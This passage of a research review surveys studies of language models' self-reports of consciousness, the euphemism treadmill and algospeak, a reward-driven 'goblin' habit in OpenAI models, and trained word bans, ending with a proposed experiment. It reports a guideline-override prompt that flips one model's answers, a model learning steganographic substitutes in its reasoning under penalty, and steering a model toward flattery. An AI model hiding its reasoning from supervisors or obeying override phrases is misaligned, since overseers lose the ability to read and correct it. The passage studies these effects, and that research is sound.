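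Six of the seven models almost never described an experience, whether the researchers asked the question by itself or after the model had written about the Roman empire or about consciousness as an idea. Claude 4 Opus described one every time when it received only the question, but only 22 per cent of the time after writing about consciousness. Berg and colleagues think that explicit talk of consciousness triggered its trained disclaimer. In DenialBench, models that wrote about consciousness denied inner experience less often afterwards, but they had chosen the topic themselves. Berg and colleagues assigned it, so their result is better evidence of the topic's effect, though only for one model.

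Berg and colleagues located internal features associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, and turned them down or up after the self-focusing prompt. The model said it was conscious 96 per cent of the time with the features turned down and 16 per cent with them turned up. Its answers to ordinary factual questions were also more truthful with the features turned down than up. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, rather than when it claims to be.

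But the same adjustment produced no claims of experience after the other prompts. If deception were behind the denials that users normally see, turning the deception features down should have produced such claims after those prompts too. Berg and colleagues reasonably argue from this result that they had not simply switched off the model's safety training, but it also limits their conclusion to what happens after an unusual prompt. They accept that a model could be imitating human writing about inner life without representing the imitation as a performance. A prompt that sounds like meditation instructions seems quite likely to bring out such writing.

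Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, looked for a hidden belief more directly. They trained classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the true answer was yes or no. Some prompts told the model always to say yes or always to say no, so that the classifiers could not rely on which word was coming next.

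Qwen3-32b then answered 51 questions about consciousness. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.98 for questions about humans and 0.16 for questions about itself. The most accurate classifier's estimates were 0.98 and 0.09, so its estimates gave no sign that the denials were untruthful. When the prompt ordered the model to say yes, it complied, but this classifier's estimate for questions about the model stayed below 0.35. Two other types of classifier largely followed the forced answers, so they are poor guides to what the model represents as true. Llama3.1-70b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b gave similar results.

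These findings are evidence against the idea that the models hide a belief that contradicts their denials in ordinary conversation. They cannot show whether the models ever held such a belief, because training a model to deny consciousness may also make it represent the denial internally as correct. Kaiser and Enderby offer two ways to reconcile their results with those of Berg and colleagues. The deception features may track compliance with training rather than deception, or the self-focusing prompt may create a state that the model otherwise lacks.

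In Maczan's experiments on three models, weakening the internal pattern behind disclaimers cut disclaimers by about 16 percentage points, but claims of experience mostly did not increase. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that each disclaimer suppresses such a claim.

### When a model's answer would be evidence

Šekrst argues that neither a denial nor a claim of inner experience from these models is evidence about their inner states. To count as evidence, a statement must be about the system that produces it, and the state it describes must have played a part in producing it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining may happen to be true when it is played, but the current weather played no part in producing it.

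The released OLMo 2 model gave answers that depended heavily on the wording of the request. Šekrst sampled 25 answers to each.

| Request | Denied being conscious | Claimed to be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 | 2 |
| The same question, with one word allowed and no hedging | 15 | 9 |
| Ignore your guidelines and answer plainly | 6 | 19 |

When Šekrst asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25 cases, including walks by a river and jogs in the park. Anyone who quotes the model's denials of inner experience as testimony would need a reason to disregard these entries.

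People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, so a learned vocabulary alone cannot disqualify a report. Šekrst replies that there is independent evidence, for example from anaesthesia and brain damage, that human reports depend on the states they describe. A model's report could qualify if it stayed the same however the question was framed, and if changing the internal state it described changed the report accordingly. Researchers would have to identify that state without relying on the model's own reports. The consciousness pattern that Kim and colleagues used does not meet this last requirement, because they derived it from claims and denials of consciousness.

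Šekrst leaves open whether models have experiences and says only that the conditions have not been met. Her tests cover models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so larger assistants could be more consistent. Her argument weakens the position of a company that quotes a model's denial to reassure the public but, as she concedes, not that of a sceptic who never relied on such denials.

It also weakens part of DeTure's case. DeTure compares a model that denies having preferences to an employee trained to deny having opinions, and warns that such training could make a model's other reports about itself less reliable. The comparison assumes the denials are false, but the warning doesn't depend on that assumption, because researchers could test it by training one copy of a model to deny experiences, leaving another alone, and comparing how accurately each reports things that can be checked. DeTure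 proposes an experiment along these lines but has not run it.

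## Why euphemisms wear out, and when the same could happen in models

Polite words for unpleasant things often become unpleasant themselves. "Toilet" once covered any care of the body, as it still does in "toilet kit", before English speakers adopted it as a delicate replacement for "water closet". Then "toilet" began to sound blunt, and people moved on to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Pinker's newspaper article *The Game of the Name* (1994) calls this the euphemism treadmill. People invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word picks up the distaste, and they have to find another. According to Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill*, Sharon Henderson Taylor had already described a "euphemism cycle" in 1974.

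There was no obvious reason for Dyirbal's avoidance words to wear out like this. A man said *jujama* for water because his mother-in-law was nearby. Nobody disliked water, so the word had no negative associations to pick up.

### How a polite word goes bad

Pinker concludes that "concepts, not words, are in charge". A new name takes on the connotations of the concept and doesn't change how people see it. He expects names for minorities to stop changing only once those groups have achieved equality and respect. Serano (2014), who writes about trans issues, reached the same view before she had heard of Pinker's term. She predicted that her "activist language merry-go-round" would continue until trans people no longer faced stigma.

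The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge state the process as a law: "Bad connotations drive out good." A connotation is the feeling a word carries beyond what it refers to. Burridge explains in *Euphemism and Language Change* that the next generation learns the euphemism as the ordinary name for the thing, so to them it no longer softens anything. "Geriatric" began in the 1920s as a neutral medical term, and by the 1960s people were using it with contempt, although doctors still use it neutrally. "Senile" once just meant "belonging to old age", and Samuel Johnson's dictionary includes the phrase "a senile maturity of judgment".

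Burridge also notes that the oldest English words for smells tend to be the most unpleasant. "Stench" dates from 893 and "stink", as a noun, from about 1000. "Odour" dates from the early 1300s and has begun to sound unpleasant, while "perfume" (1667) and "aroma" (1800s) still sound pleasant. However, the pleasant words all came from French, which English speakers have long used to make things sound refined, so their origin could explain much of the pattern regardless of their age.

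### The clinical words for intellectual disability

Stollznow (2020), in *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill*, describes one of the longest documented chains. Most of its dates are approximate.

| Term | When it appeared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Idiot | 14th century | Doctors dropped it, and it survives as an insult |
| Imbecile | 16th century | The same |
| Moron | Later, replacing "simpleton" and "feebleminded" | The same |
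| Mentally handicapped | Replaced the three terms above | Acquired negative connotations in the 1960s |
| Mental retardation | Mid-20th century | Became a strong insult almost immediately |
| Special | Replaced "mental retardation" | Many people find it patronising |
| Intellectual disability | Current term | Still acceptable |

The history is less orderly than the table. Doctors used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" together in one system for classifying intelligence, and the later terms overlapped too. Some words also became derogatory in only some of their uses. "Handicapped" is now mostly derogatory when it refers to a person, but people still accept it for a parking space.

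The more general words for disability have a similar history. In an essay quoted in Languagehat's *McWhorter on The Euphemism Treadmill*, the linguist John McWhorter traces them from "crippled", which began as a sympathetic word, through "handicapped" and "disabled" to "differently abled". The International Society for the Rehabilitation of the Disabled renamed itself Rehabilitation International, and now prefers "RI". McWhorter considers the treadmill healthy. In his view, people have to keep renewing their euphemisms because attitudes change more slowly than vocabulary, and the old attitudes eventually attach to each new word.

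### A test with "special needs"

A history of replacements cannot establish that a word was dropped because of its connotation. *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* (Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how people respond to that term. The researchers recruited 530 American adults online and analysed the answers of 527. Each participant read six short scenarios and ranked four people in each, for example as possible roommates, pupils for a crowded class or partners on a work project.

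In three of the six scenarios, one person was described as having "special needs", "a disability" or a particular disability, such as blindness or Down syndrome, with each label used once. Other participants read the same descriptions with the labels switched or left out, so only a few words differed. If the descriptions were equally appealing, each person would come last 25 per cent of the time.

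| Description | Ranked last |
|---|---|
| No label | 26.6% |
| Has a disability | 33.4% |
| Has a particular disability | 34.7% |
| Has special needs | 40.4% |

The euphemism therefore did worse than the plain word it was meant to soften. The gap of 7 points between "special needs" and "a disability" is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.009$). The evidence for a gap between "special needs" and a particular disability is weaker. Gernsbacher and colleagues report $p = 0.028$ from a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double that to 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

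The result also depended on whether participants had a personal connection to disability, for instance through a relative or friend. About 37 per cent had one, and they put people with "special needs" last roughly as often as people with "a disability".

Participants then wrote down the first thoughts each term brought to mind. Among those without a personal connection, 54 per cent of the emotional responses to "special needs" were negative, compared with 45 per cent for "disability". Among those with one, the figures were 41 and 33 per cent.

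Gernsbacher and colleagues conclude that "special needs" has become more negative than the term it replaced. The euphemism treadmill would produce this result, but the experiment measured the term at only one time, so it cannot show whether "special needs" ever sounded better. Participants also associated "special needs" more with developmental disabilities, such as autism and Down syndrome, and less with physical ones, than they did the older term. Someone who rejected a roommate with "special needs" may therefore have been picturing a different disability rather than reacting to the term's negative connotations.

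Measuring the decline itself would require ratings of the same word from different years. Most large studies of old texts instead count how often people use a word, which is easier. In Google's collection of digitised books, for example, "special needs" became much more common in the late twentieth century, while "handicapped" became less common.

Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, assembled 106 pairs of a euphemism and the word it replaces. They searched for them in Reddit posts, *New York Times* articles and speeches from the US Congress and the Canadian Parliament, the oldest from 1951. For each pair they calculated

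$$p = \frac{\text{uses of the euphemism}}{\text{uses of the euphemism} + \text{uses of the word it replaces}}$$

Some expressions appear on both sides of the list because they represent different stages of the treadmill. For example, "illegal immigrant" is the polite alternative to "illegal alien" and also the word that "undocumented immigrant" replaces. Kapron-King and Xu tested whether women use euphemisms more than men and found that they do not. A rising $p$ means people are switching to the newer word, but it does not measure whether the older one had begun to sound worse.

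### Euphemisms that last for centuries

Some euphemisms have hardly worn out. English speakers have said "sleep with" for having sex since the tenth century, "lose" for having someone die since the twelfth, and "pass away" for dying since the fourteenth. "A certain age" has been a polite way to avoid giving a woman's age since the early 1700s.

McGlone, Beck and Pfiester, whose 2006 study Burridge discusses, argue that familiarity protects a euphemism because people process a familiar phrase without thinking about it, whereas a new one makes them wonder what the speaker is avoiding. In their survey, people judged "pass away" more polite than "jump the last hurdle". Burridge accepts part of this but objects that a euphemism has to survive before it can become familiar. She notes that the ones that survive tend to be vague and refer only remotely to their subject, and she finds it a mystery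 why some last so long.

McGlone and colleagues explain the toilet words differently. They think people changed the name because the room and its fittings changed. Burridge replies that changes in technology rarely make people rename things. Cars have changed enormously but are still called cars, and we still say "dashboard", though the word once meant a board that kept mud off a coach driver.

The toilet words are also a weak example because, as a commenter on Languagehat's post pointed out, the old ones never became unusable. Someone who asks for the bathroom rather than the restroom is unlikely to offend anybody. People keep inventing new terms, but the older ones remain available, much as speakers still remembered many words that had fallen under a name taboo.

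### A small model of the decline

A simple calculation can show which conditions make a euphemism wear out quickly. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a word's connotation $c$ runs from −1, very bad, to 1, very good, and the stigma attached to the thing it names is $s$. Each year the connotation closes 10 per cent of its gap to the stigma, so after $t$ years it is

$$c_t = s + (c_0 - s) \cdot 0.9^t$$

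Let the word start at 0.2 with a stigma of −1. The gap is 1.2, so in the first year the connotation drops by 0.12, to 0.08. In the second it drops by 0.108, to about −0.03. If people replace the word once it reaches −0.5, when the gap has shrunk to 0.5, it lasts for

$$t = \frac{\ln(0.5/1.2)}{\ln 0.9} \approx 8.3 \text{ years}$$

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Years until replacement |
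|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| The word starts at 0.8 | 12.2 |
| It closes 5% of the gap each year | 17.1 |
| The stigma is −0.6 | 19.7 |
| The stigma is −0.4 | Never |

In this calculation, a much nicer word lasts less than four years longer before it needs replacing. Reducing the stigma works better, and below a certain level of stigma the word never needs replacing, as Pinker and Serano argue. The calculation assumes that stigma causes the word's decline, so it isn't evidence for their view.

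Real words seem to decline more slowly. "Geriatric" took about 40 years to become contemptuous, which would mean closing about 2.2 per cent of the gap each year if the other numbers stayed the same. For "pass away" to last 600 years, the rate would have to be below 0.15 per cent. No single rate fits both expressions. Perhaps vague phrases absorb stigma more slowly, or death carries too little stigma to make its euphemisms objectionable.

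Another of Languagehat's commenters wondered whether people could escape the problem by changing terms fast enough. In this model they could. If they replaced the word every three years, no word would fall below about −0.13, but everyone would have to keep learning new ones.

### What keeps the cycle going

The euphemism treadmill requires a stigma that outlasts each word, and enough use for people to learn the stigma along with the word. Someone also has to keep changing which words are acceptable, because people will otherwise go on using a word after it becomes stigmatized. Speakers often do this informally when they notice that a word makes others wince, but institutions can do it too. Pinker was writing about new guidelines at the *Los Angeles Times* that banned or restricted some 150 words and phrases.

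Those guidelines also show that a ban can outlive the stigma behind it. They included "Dutch treat", which goes back to the naval rivalry between England and the Netherlands. Pinker doubts that Americans still connect such idioms with the Dutch after three centuries. If he is right, a replacement for "Dutch treat" would pick up no stigma and could last indefinitely. A replaced word can also return to use. By Pinker's account, "slum" gave way to "ghetto" and then to "inner city", before the *Los Angeles Times* returned to "slum".

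### When software enforces the rule

Social media platforms often use a program to decide whether a word is acceptable. Users who think it will remove or hide their posts invent substitutes, known as algospeak. "Unalive", for "kill" or "dead", is probably the best known. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that users worried about words such as "lesbian" and "dead", and gives "le$bean" as one workaround. The paper describes what users feared, and a user who avoids a word out of caution never learns whether the platform would have blocked it.

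*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) points out that algospeak reverses the usual purpose of a secret code. Its users want a broad human audience to understand them, but not the software. The Semai had a similar aim when they used obscure names for tigers.

Moderators respond by adding the new words to their lists. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) calls this "a self-compounding problem", because banning terms encourages users to create new ones. Some users rely on images and sounds instead of words.

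This cycle resembles the euphemism treadmill, but here a coded word becomes useless because the software recognises it, even if it still sounds harmless to people. Burridge describes the same pressure on drug slang, and a White House glossary listed more than 2,300 such terms. Once outsiders understand a term, its users need a new one, as happened with the pandanus words of New Guinea. A platform can therefore cause rapid turnover without stigma, as long as it keeps updating its list.

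Fillies and colleagues tested how heavily a message can be disguised before readers lose its meaning. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered one to five words in each, using seven kinds of disguise, to make 700 versions. Language models judged whether each version contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to reconstruct the original words.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed the misinformation in half the sentences when about 2.7 words in each were replaced with code words. But less than one code word per sentence, on average, was enough to stop it from reconstructing half of them. When words were respelled by sound instead, the model could usually reconstruct them and still recognised most of the misinformation.

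The code words did badly partly because they were new to the model and partly because it had to recover almost the exact wording, whereas a person might get the gist. In a real community, people learn a code word by seeing it repeatedly, and Fillies and colleagues expect this shared knowledge to let readers understand more heavily disguised language. But wide use also makes a code word easier for moderators to notice and ban.

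### Whether a model's vocabulary can drift

A language model with fixed weights cannot go through this cycle by itself, because nothing it writes changes the weights. A user could produce a brief version within one conversation by telling the model not to say "knife", then "blade", then "cutter". These bans would not carry over to the next conversation, where the model could say "knife" again.

Readers' sense of which words are polite does change, however. Pinker describes older people who innocently say "Oriental" or "crippled" after others have come to find those words offensive. A model that was never retrained would be in the same position. It would keep using the polite words of its training data after its readers had stopped finding them polite.

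Users may not know when a model's weights have changed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name. Someone comparing the service's vocabulary before and after that date might think that a single model's vocabulary had drifted.

Real drift becomes possible when developers train a new model on text that earlier models wrote. Some do this deliberately, but it can also happen when they collect published writing. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A developer who trains a model on such abstracts will also train it on the words that earlier models use unusually often. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal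 habits in the newest models, so it is largely unknown how far vocabulary drifts from one generation to the next.

A developer who trained each new model on the last one's output could recreate the conditions for a euphemism treadmill. Penalties from the scoring system used in training would take the place of social stigma. If the system only searched for a fixed list of words, it would not penalise a substitute that wasn't on the list, however often the model used it. If it penalised the subject in any wording, or if the developer kept adding substitutes to the list, each replacement would eventually lose points too. Training would then favour new substitutes, unless dropping the subject altogether scored better.

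### The goblins

OpenAI's goblins are a well-documented example of a word spreading through a line of models. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT:

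$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit.

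OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit could persist without the personality that had encouraged it. OpenAI does not report training a copy of the model without the reused answers, which would have been the most direct test of whether reusing them reinforced the habit.

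OpenAI's instruction to Codex came later. Willison (2026) recorded its wording on 28 April, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the sentence appeared twice in the instructions. The first creatures OpenAI counted were goblins and gremlins, but the instruction also named four others and covered animals in general.

OpenAI found the other creatures on this list, including trolls and pigeons, while investigating the same fine-tuning data, before the instruction existed. They were additional habits, and nothing indicates that any of them replaced "goblin" after it was banned. "Goblin" also had no stigma to pass on to a replacement. Training had rewarded the word, and OpenAI's employees found the goblins funny until there were too many of them.

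Slang is a closer comparison than euphemism. Burridge notes that many expressions disappear because overuse makes them dull before they can become offensive. At the University of North Carolina, fewer than 10 per cent of students' slang expressions lasted fifteen years.

Codex could still have replaced "goblin" with another word after the ban. Gizmodo's reporter looked at one user's chat logs and thought GPT-5.5 was using "goblin" much as people use "thingy". If so, Codex would still have had things to refer to vaguely, and the instruction allowed any word for them that did not name a creature. OpenAI gives no figures for what Codex wrote instead.

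The complaint that a model sounds like a machine may be the closest thing to a lasting stigma on its ordinary vocabulary. Wu and colleagues list "delve" and "intricate" among the words that models overuse, along with stock openings and routine praise. Suppose a developer bans "delve", the next model overuses "explore", and readers begin to treat "explore" as a sign of machine writing too. If the developer then bans "explore" and the same thing happens with another word, that would be a treadmill. Repeating Paech and colleagues' search for overused phrases could show whether this happens.

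## What taboo languages predict about trained bans, and how to test it

The evidence from human taboos, together with what researchers know about models, suggests five predictions about bans that developers train into a model:

1. If training penalises a list of words but the model still needs the subject, it will settle on a fixed substitute.
2. If training penalises the subject in any wording, the model will become vague about it and get worse at neighbouring subjects.
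3. If training also supplies an approved replacement, the model will improvise fewer circumlocutions.
4. Replacements will change only if developers train the model repeatedly and update the ban between rounds.
5. Human name taboos often spread to words that sound like the name. Bans in models will spread to words that share a stem or a meaning with the banned one.

Any of these could be wrong, and the human evidence supports some of them much better than others.

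### Why the scope of a ban should matter

A speaker under a taboo and a model under a penalty both have to choose from the wordings that remain. Tahitians who had to give up the word *fetu* could still talk precisely about stars, but if a rule bans the subject itself, every precise wording breaks it. This reasoning applies whatever a model wants or fears. It requires only that some wordings are penalized and that getting the message across is rewarded, and reinforcement learning can supply both conditions.

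For example, suppose a model has to explain how to fillet a fish. Each answer earns a task score from 0 to 1 and loses 1 point for a violation. Under a list ban, only the word "knife" counts as a violation. Under a subject ban, an answer counts as a violation if a second model, acting as a judge, recognises a reference to a knife.

| Instruction | Task score | Chance that the judge recognises a knife | Average total, list ban | Average total, subject ban |
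|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a knife along the backbone | 1.0 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Run a blade along the backbone | 0.95 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.0 |
| Separate the flesh from the backbone | 0.7 | 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ask the fishmonger for fillets | 0.2 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

"Blade" gets the highest reward under the list ban but none under the subject ban, because the judge recognises it as easily as a cook does. The vague instruction gets the highest reward under the subject ban because a cook can follow most of it without being told which tool to use.

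The size of the penalty also matters. With a penalty of 3 points per violation, the vague instruction falls to −0.2 and the fishmonger answer scores highest. With a penalty of only 0.2, naming the knife scores 0.8, more than any alternative, and the subject ban fails. The same ban could therefore produce slips, vagueness or avoidance, depending on the penalty the developer chose. In a description of a kitchen, where mentioning the knife adds nothing to the task score, even a small penalty favours leaving it out.

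### Where people and models differ

People under a taboo know the rule. A Kwaio man who learns an ancestor's name can work out which words to avoid, including words nobody has ever corrected him for using. A model learns what to avoid only from the texts that the scoring system marked down. Suppose the banned topic is knives and the scoring system seldom recognises "santoku", a kind of Japanese kitchen knife. Training could then teach the model to write "santoku" everywhere as a substitute, which weakens the prediction that a ban will make the model vague.

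Speakers also share their replacements with their listeners. Chloe and George gave Dixon the same answers because they had both learned Jalnguy. During training, nobody has to understand a model's replacement unless the scoring system includes a reader, so the replacement could vary from text to text or be unintelligible to readers. That weakens the prediction of a fixed substitute. It also weakens the prediction about approved replacements, because a model may use an approved word in a sense its readers don't expect.

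*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes words of this kind, which it calls machine-only synonyms. Researchers taught a model new words for certain kinds of answer, then had it list synonyms for them. One synonym it gave for the word for flattering answers was "unrivaled". Few people would understand a request for an "unrivaled" answer as a request for compliments, but it made the model more flattering, closing 25 per cent of the gap between its ordinary answers and the training examples.

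People who fear punishment have a reason to stay well away from a forbidden word. A model only loses points, which training weighs against points earned elsewhere, so it may stay as close to the banned subject as the scoring allows. This weakens the prediction that a ban will also worsen the model's answers on neighbouring subjects. If those answers do get worse, the more likely cause is that the model represents related subjects in similar ways.

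People also judge each other's words every day, whereas a training penalty has no further effect once training ends. The prediction about drift allows for this by requiring new rounds of training. But human euphemisms wear out because people dislike the thing they refer to, and a developer who adds "blade" to a list of banned words may not dislike blades. Word turnover in such an experiment would therefore resemble algospeak and be only weak evidence of a euphemism treadmill.

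The prediction about spread relies least on human evidence. It differs from the human pattern because a text model processes tokens rather than sounds. The taboo records give researchers a reason to look for spread, but not a way to predict which words a model's ban would affect.

### What trained models have done so far

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that a small model penalised for using certain terms in its written reasoning switched to others and kept solving the task in the same way. The task still required the model to refer to the subject, which is a condition of the prediction. But the model was writing for its own use, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would choose a substitute that other readers understand.

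Most of the evidence on damage to neighbouring subjects comes from unlearning. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and assembled 100 sets of 50 passages, with each set drawn from a single subject. They made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn one set at a time, then tested what other knowledge had been damaged. The table gives the results for Llama after gradient ascent.

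| Material tested | Perplexity compared with before | Change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned passages | 5.20 times | −9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same subject | 3.80 times | −3.6 points |
| Passages on other subjects | 2.42 times | −2.9 points |

Su and colleagues compare the damage on a logarithmic scale:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity ratio on other passages})}{\ln(\text{perplexity ratio on unlearned passages})}$$

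A value of 0 means the unlearning did not damage the other passages, and 1 means it damaged them as much as its target. The formula gives 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects when applied to the averages in the table.

Unlearning damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects more than knowledge of distant ones, but much of the damage was general. The gap between the two was only 0.7 percentage points in the multiple-choice test. Gradient ascent does nothing to protect other knowledge. Two gentler methods showed the same order of damage, but they raised perplexity on the unlearned passages by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65.

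These experiments lowered the probability of particular texts. Training that penalizes a subject in any wording would instead score the model's own output, and could have different side effects. The best hint from deployed models comes from DenialBench, where models that denied having preferences also chose fewer writing prompts about consciousness, though the models compared were very different from each other.

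Paech and colleagues' experiments with overused phrases provide the closest evidence on approved replacements. Their method promotes several replacements for each banned word, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) promotes one. When a language model scored long stories, the original gemma-3-12b received 51.3, the versions trained with several replacements received between 47.5 and 52.3, and the DPO versions received between 26.9 and 36.6. On school mathematics problems, the original answered 88.8 per cent correctly, the versions trained with several replacements 87.6 to 88.9 per cent, and the DPO versions 84.7 to 86.4 per cent.

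This suggests that a ban does less harm when the model has several acceptable alternatives. The comparison does not test the prediction, because both methods supplied at least one replacement and they also differ in how they limit changes to the model. The stories also didn't need the banned phrases. A proper test would apply the same penalty with and without an approved word, in tasks that need the banned concept.

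### Whether words have already begun to drift

Scientific papers show what looks like drift. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted words in about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and looked for changes in trend after 2022. Of 14,484 words, 796 surged, 199 declined and 71 rose and then dropped. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. "Realm" and "intricate" also rose and dropped, while "underscore" and "establish" surged.

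*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports the same contrast in articles from one publisher, where "delve" declined in 2025 but "underscore" kept increasing.

"Underscore" does not seem to have replaced "delve". The words mean different things, and a replacement should take off when the older word falls, but "underscore" began to surge while "delve" was still rising.

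The cause of the fall is unclear too. Bekkerman and colleagues think it fits both changes to the models and growing public awareness of machine-written text. Developers may have trained their models to use "delve" less, or authors may have started deleting a word that made readers suspicious. Authors may also have picked up "underscore" from other papers without using a model. Counting words in a model's own output would remove the authors' influence.

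The training experiment by Skaf and colleagues is better evidence because they controlled the ban. Each time they extended the list, the model switched to another substitute, as the drift prediction implies for an updated ban. To show that the updates caused the changes, researchers would also need to train a copy of the model for just as long with the original list.

### How a ban might spread

Safety training offers some clues about how trained bans spread, because it makes models sensitive to individual words as well as to requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models on requests that all of them had answered. Adding one unrelated harm word to the end of a request raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

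They then estimated how strongly each of 71,583 words pushed Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal. They could predict fairly well how the words ranked on this measure from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the model takes context into account. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match.

Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so this result fits the prediction that bans spread by meaning. But embeddings can also reflect spelling and word frequency. The experiment measured how a model responds to words in its input, which may differ from how it avoids words in its output. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the estimates with other requests, the new ranking correlated with the first at only 0.32, so any test of spread should use many different contexts.

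*Diff Mining* shows more directly which words change together, although its cat-loving model had a preference rather than a ban. The ten tokens that rose most often included "animal" and "pet" as well as forms of "cat", but no words that merely sound like "cat".

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) both report that unlearning also seems to do the most damage to material whose internal representation is closest to that of the forgotten material. Texts can have similar representations without sharing a subject. Yoon and colleagues found that questions with the same sentence pattern had more similar representations, and that training on them pushed the weights in more similar directions. A ban learned from "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" could therefore spread to the same question about an author born somewhere else.

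A ban could also spread through spelling. The training method of Paech and colleagues acts on the first token of each banned phrase, so it could suppress other words that begin with that token. The result would resemble the first-syllable rule that Kambaata and Sidamo wives follow.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal. The closest study to it is Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon". Some copies learned to give clues without saying the word, and others learned to refuse when a user tried to get them to reveal it. Both kinds rarely said the word, but the clue-giving copies mostly kept giving clues or otherwise answering, while the refusing copies refused much more often.

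The examples thus determined whether the ban led to circumlocution or refusal. Training the ban with reinforcement learning would give the model no examples to copy, so the results would show what the ban does by itself. Qwen3-8B would be a reasonable choice again, since its weights are public and the results would be easy to compare with earlier ones.

Researchers would train separate copies of the model under different bans, here with knives as the example.

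| Version | What the model receives | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | The same training tasks and rewards, without a penalty | Effects of the training itself |
| Unrelated ban | A penalty for "whale" and its plural | Effects of having any ban |
| Instructed ban | A prompt forbidding "knife" and "knives" | Differences between instructed and trained bans |
| List ban | A penalty for "knife" and "knives" | Fixed substitutes, spread |
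| List ban with approved word | The same penalty, and a small reward for using "cutter" instead | Approved replacements |
| Subject ban | A penalty whenever a judge recognises a knife | Vagueness, damage to neighbouring subjects |
| Unlearning | Training to forget a set of texts about knives | Whether removing knowledge differs from penalising words |

All the versions trained by reinforcement learning would receive the same reward for doing their tasks well. If only some versions received it, they might look more inventive than the others because of that reward.

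The list ban and the subject ban would also have to suppress the word equally well. If one left "knife" in 10 per cent of texts and the other in none, differences in wording might reflect the strength of the ban rather than its scope. Researchers could adjust each penalty until the word appears in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts that need it. They should also train the subject ban at two or three other strengths, because the fish example suggests that a stronger penalty can turn vagueness into avoidance.

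Testing bans on ten everyday things, rather than only knives, would give a better idea of how far the findings generalise, since a result for one word could depend on some peculiarity of that word. The models could also serve as controls for one another, with the model banned from discussing whales as the control for the one banned from discussing knives, and vice versa. Training each version two or three times from different random starting points would show how much of a result is due to chance.

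Half of the tasks should require the model to refer to the banned thing. For knives, these could include explaining how to fillet a fish, giving first aid for a cut, or summarising a story in which a knife matters. The other half should be tasks that don't, such as describing a kitchen or writing about a market. OpenAI's ban on goblins made a similar distinction, allowing Codex to mention creatures when "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. A penalty on a list of words has no such exception, so the model would have to learn one from the task reward.

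Some tasks should also differ substantially from the training tasks, because a penalty could spread beyond its original setting, as OpenAI's Nerdy reward did.

To test for drift, researchers would find the most common replacement after the first round, add it to the list of banned words and train the model again. If "blade" had replaced "knife", the second list would contain both. As a control, a second copy of the model would get the same amount of training with the original list. Four or five rounds would probably be enough to see whether the replacement keeps changing.

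### Measuring what leaks

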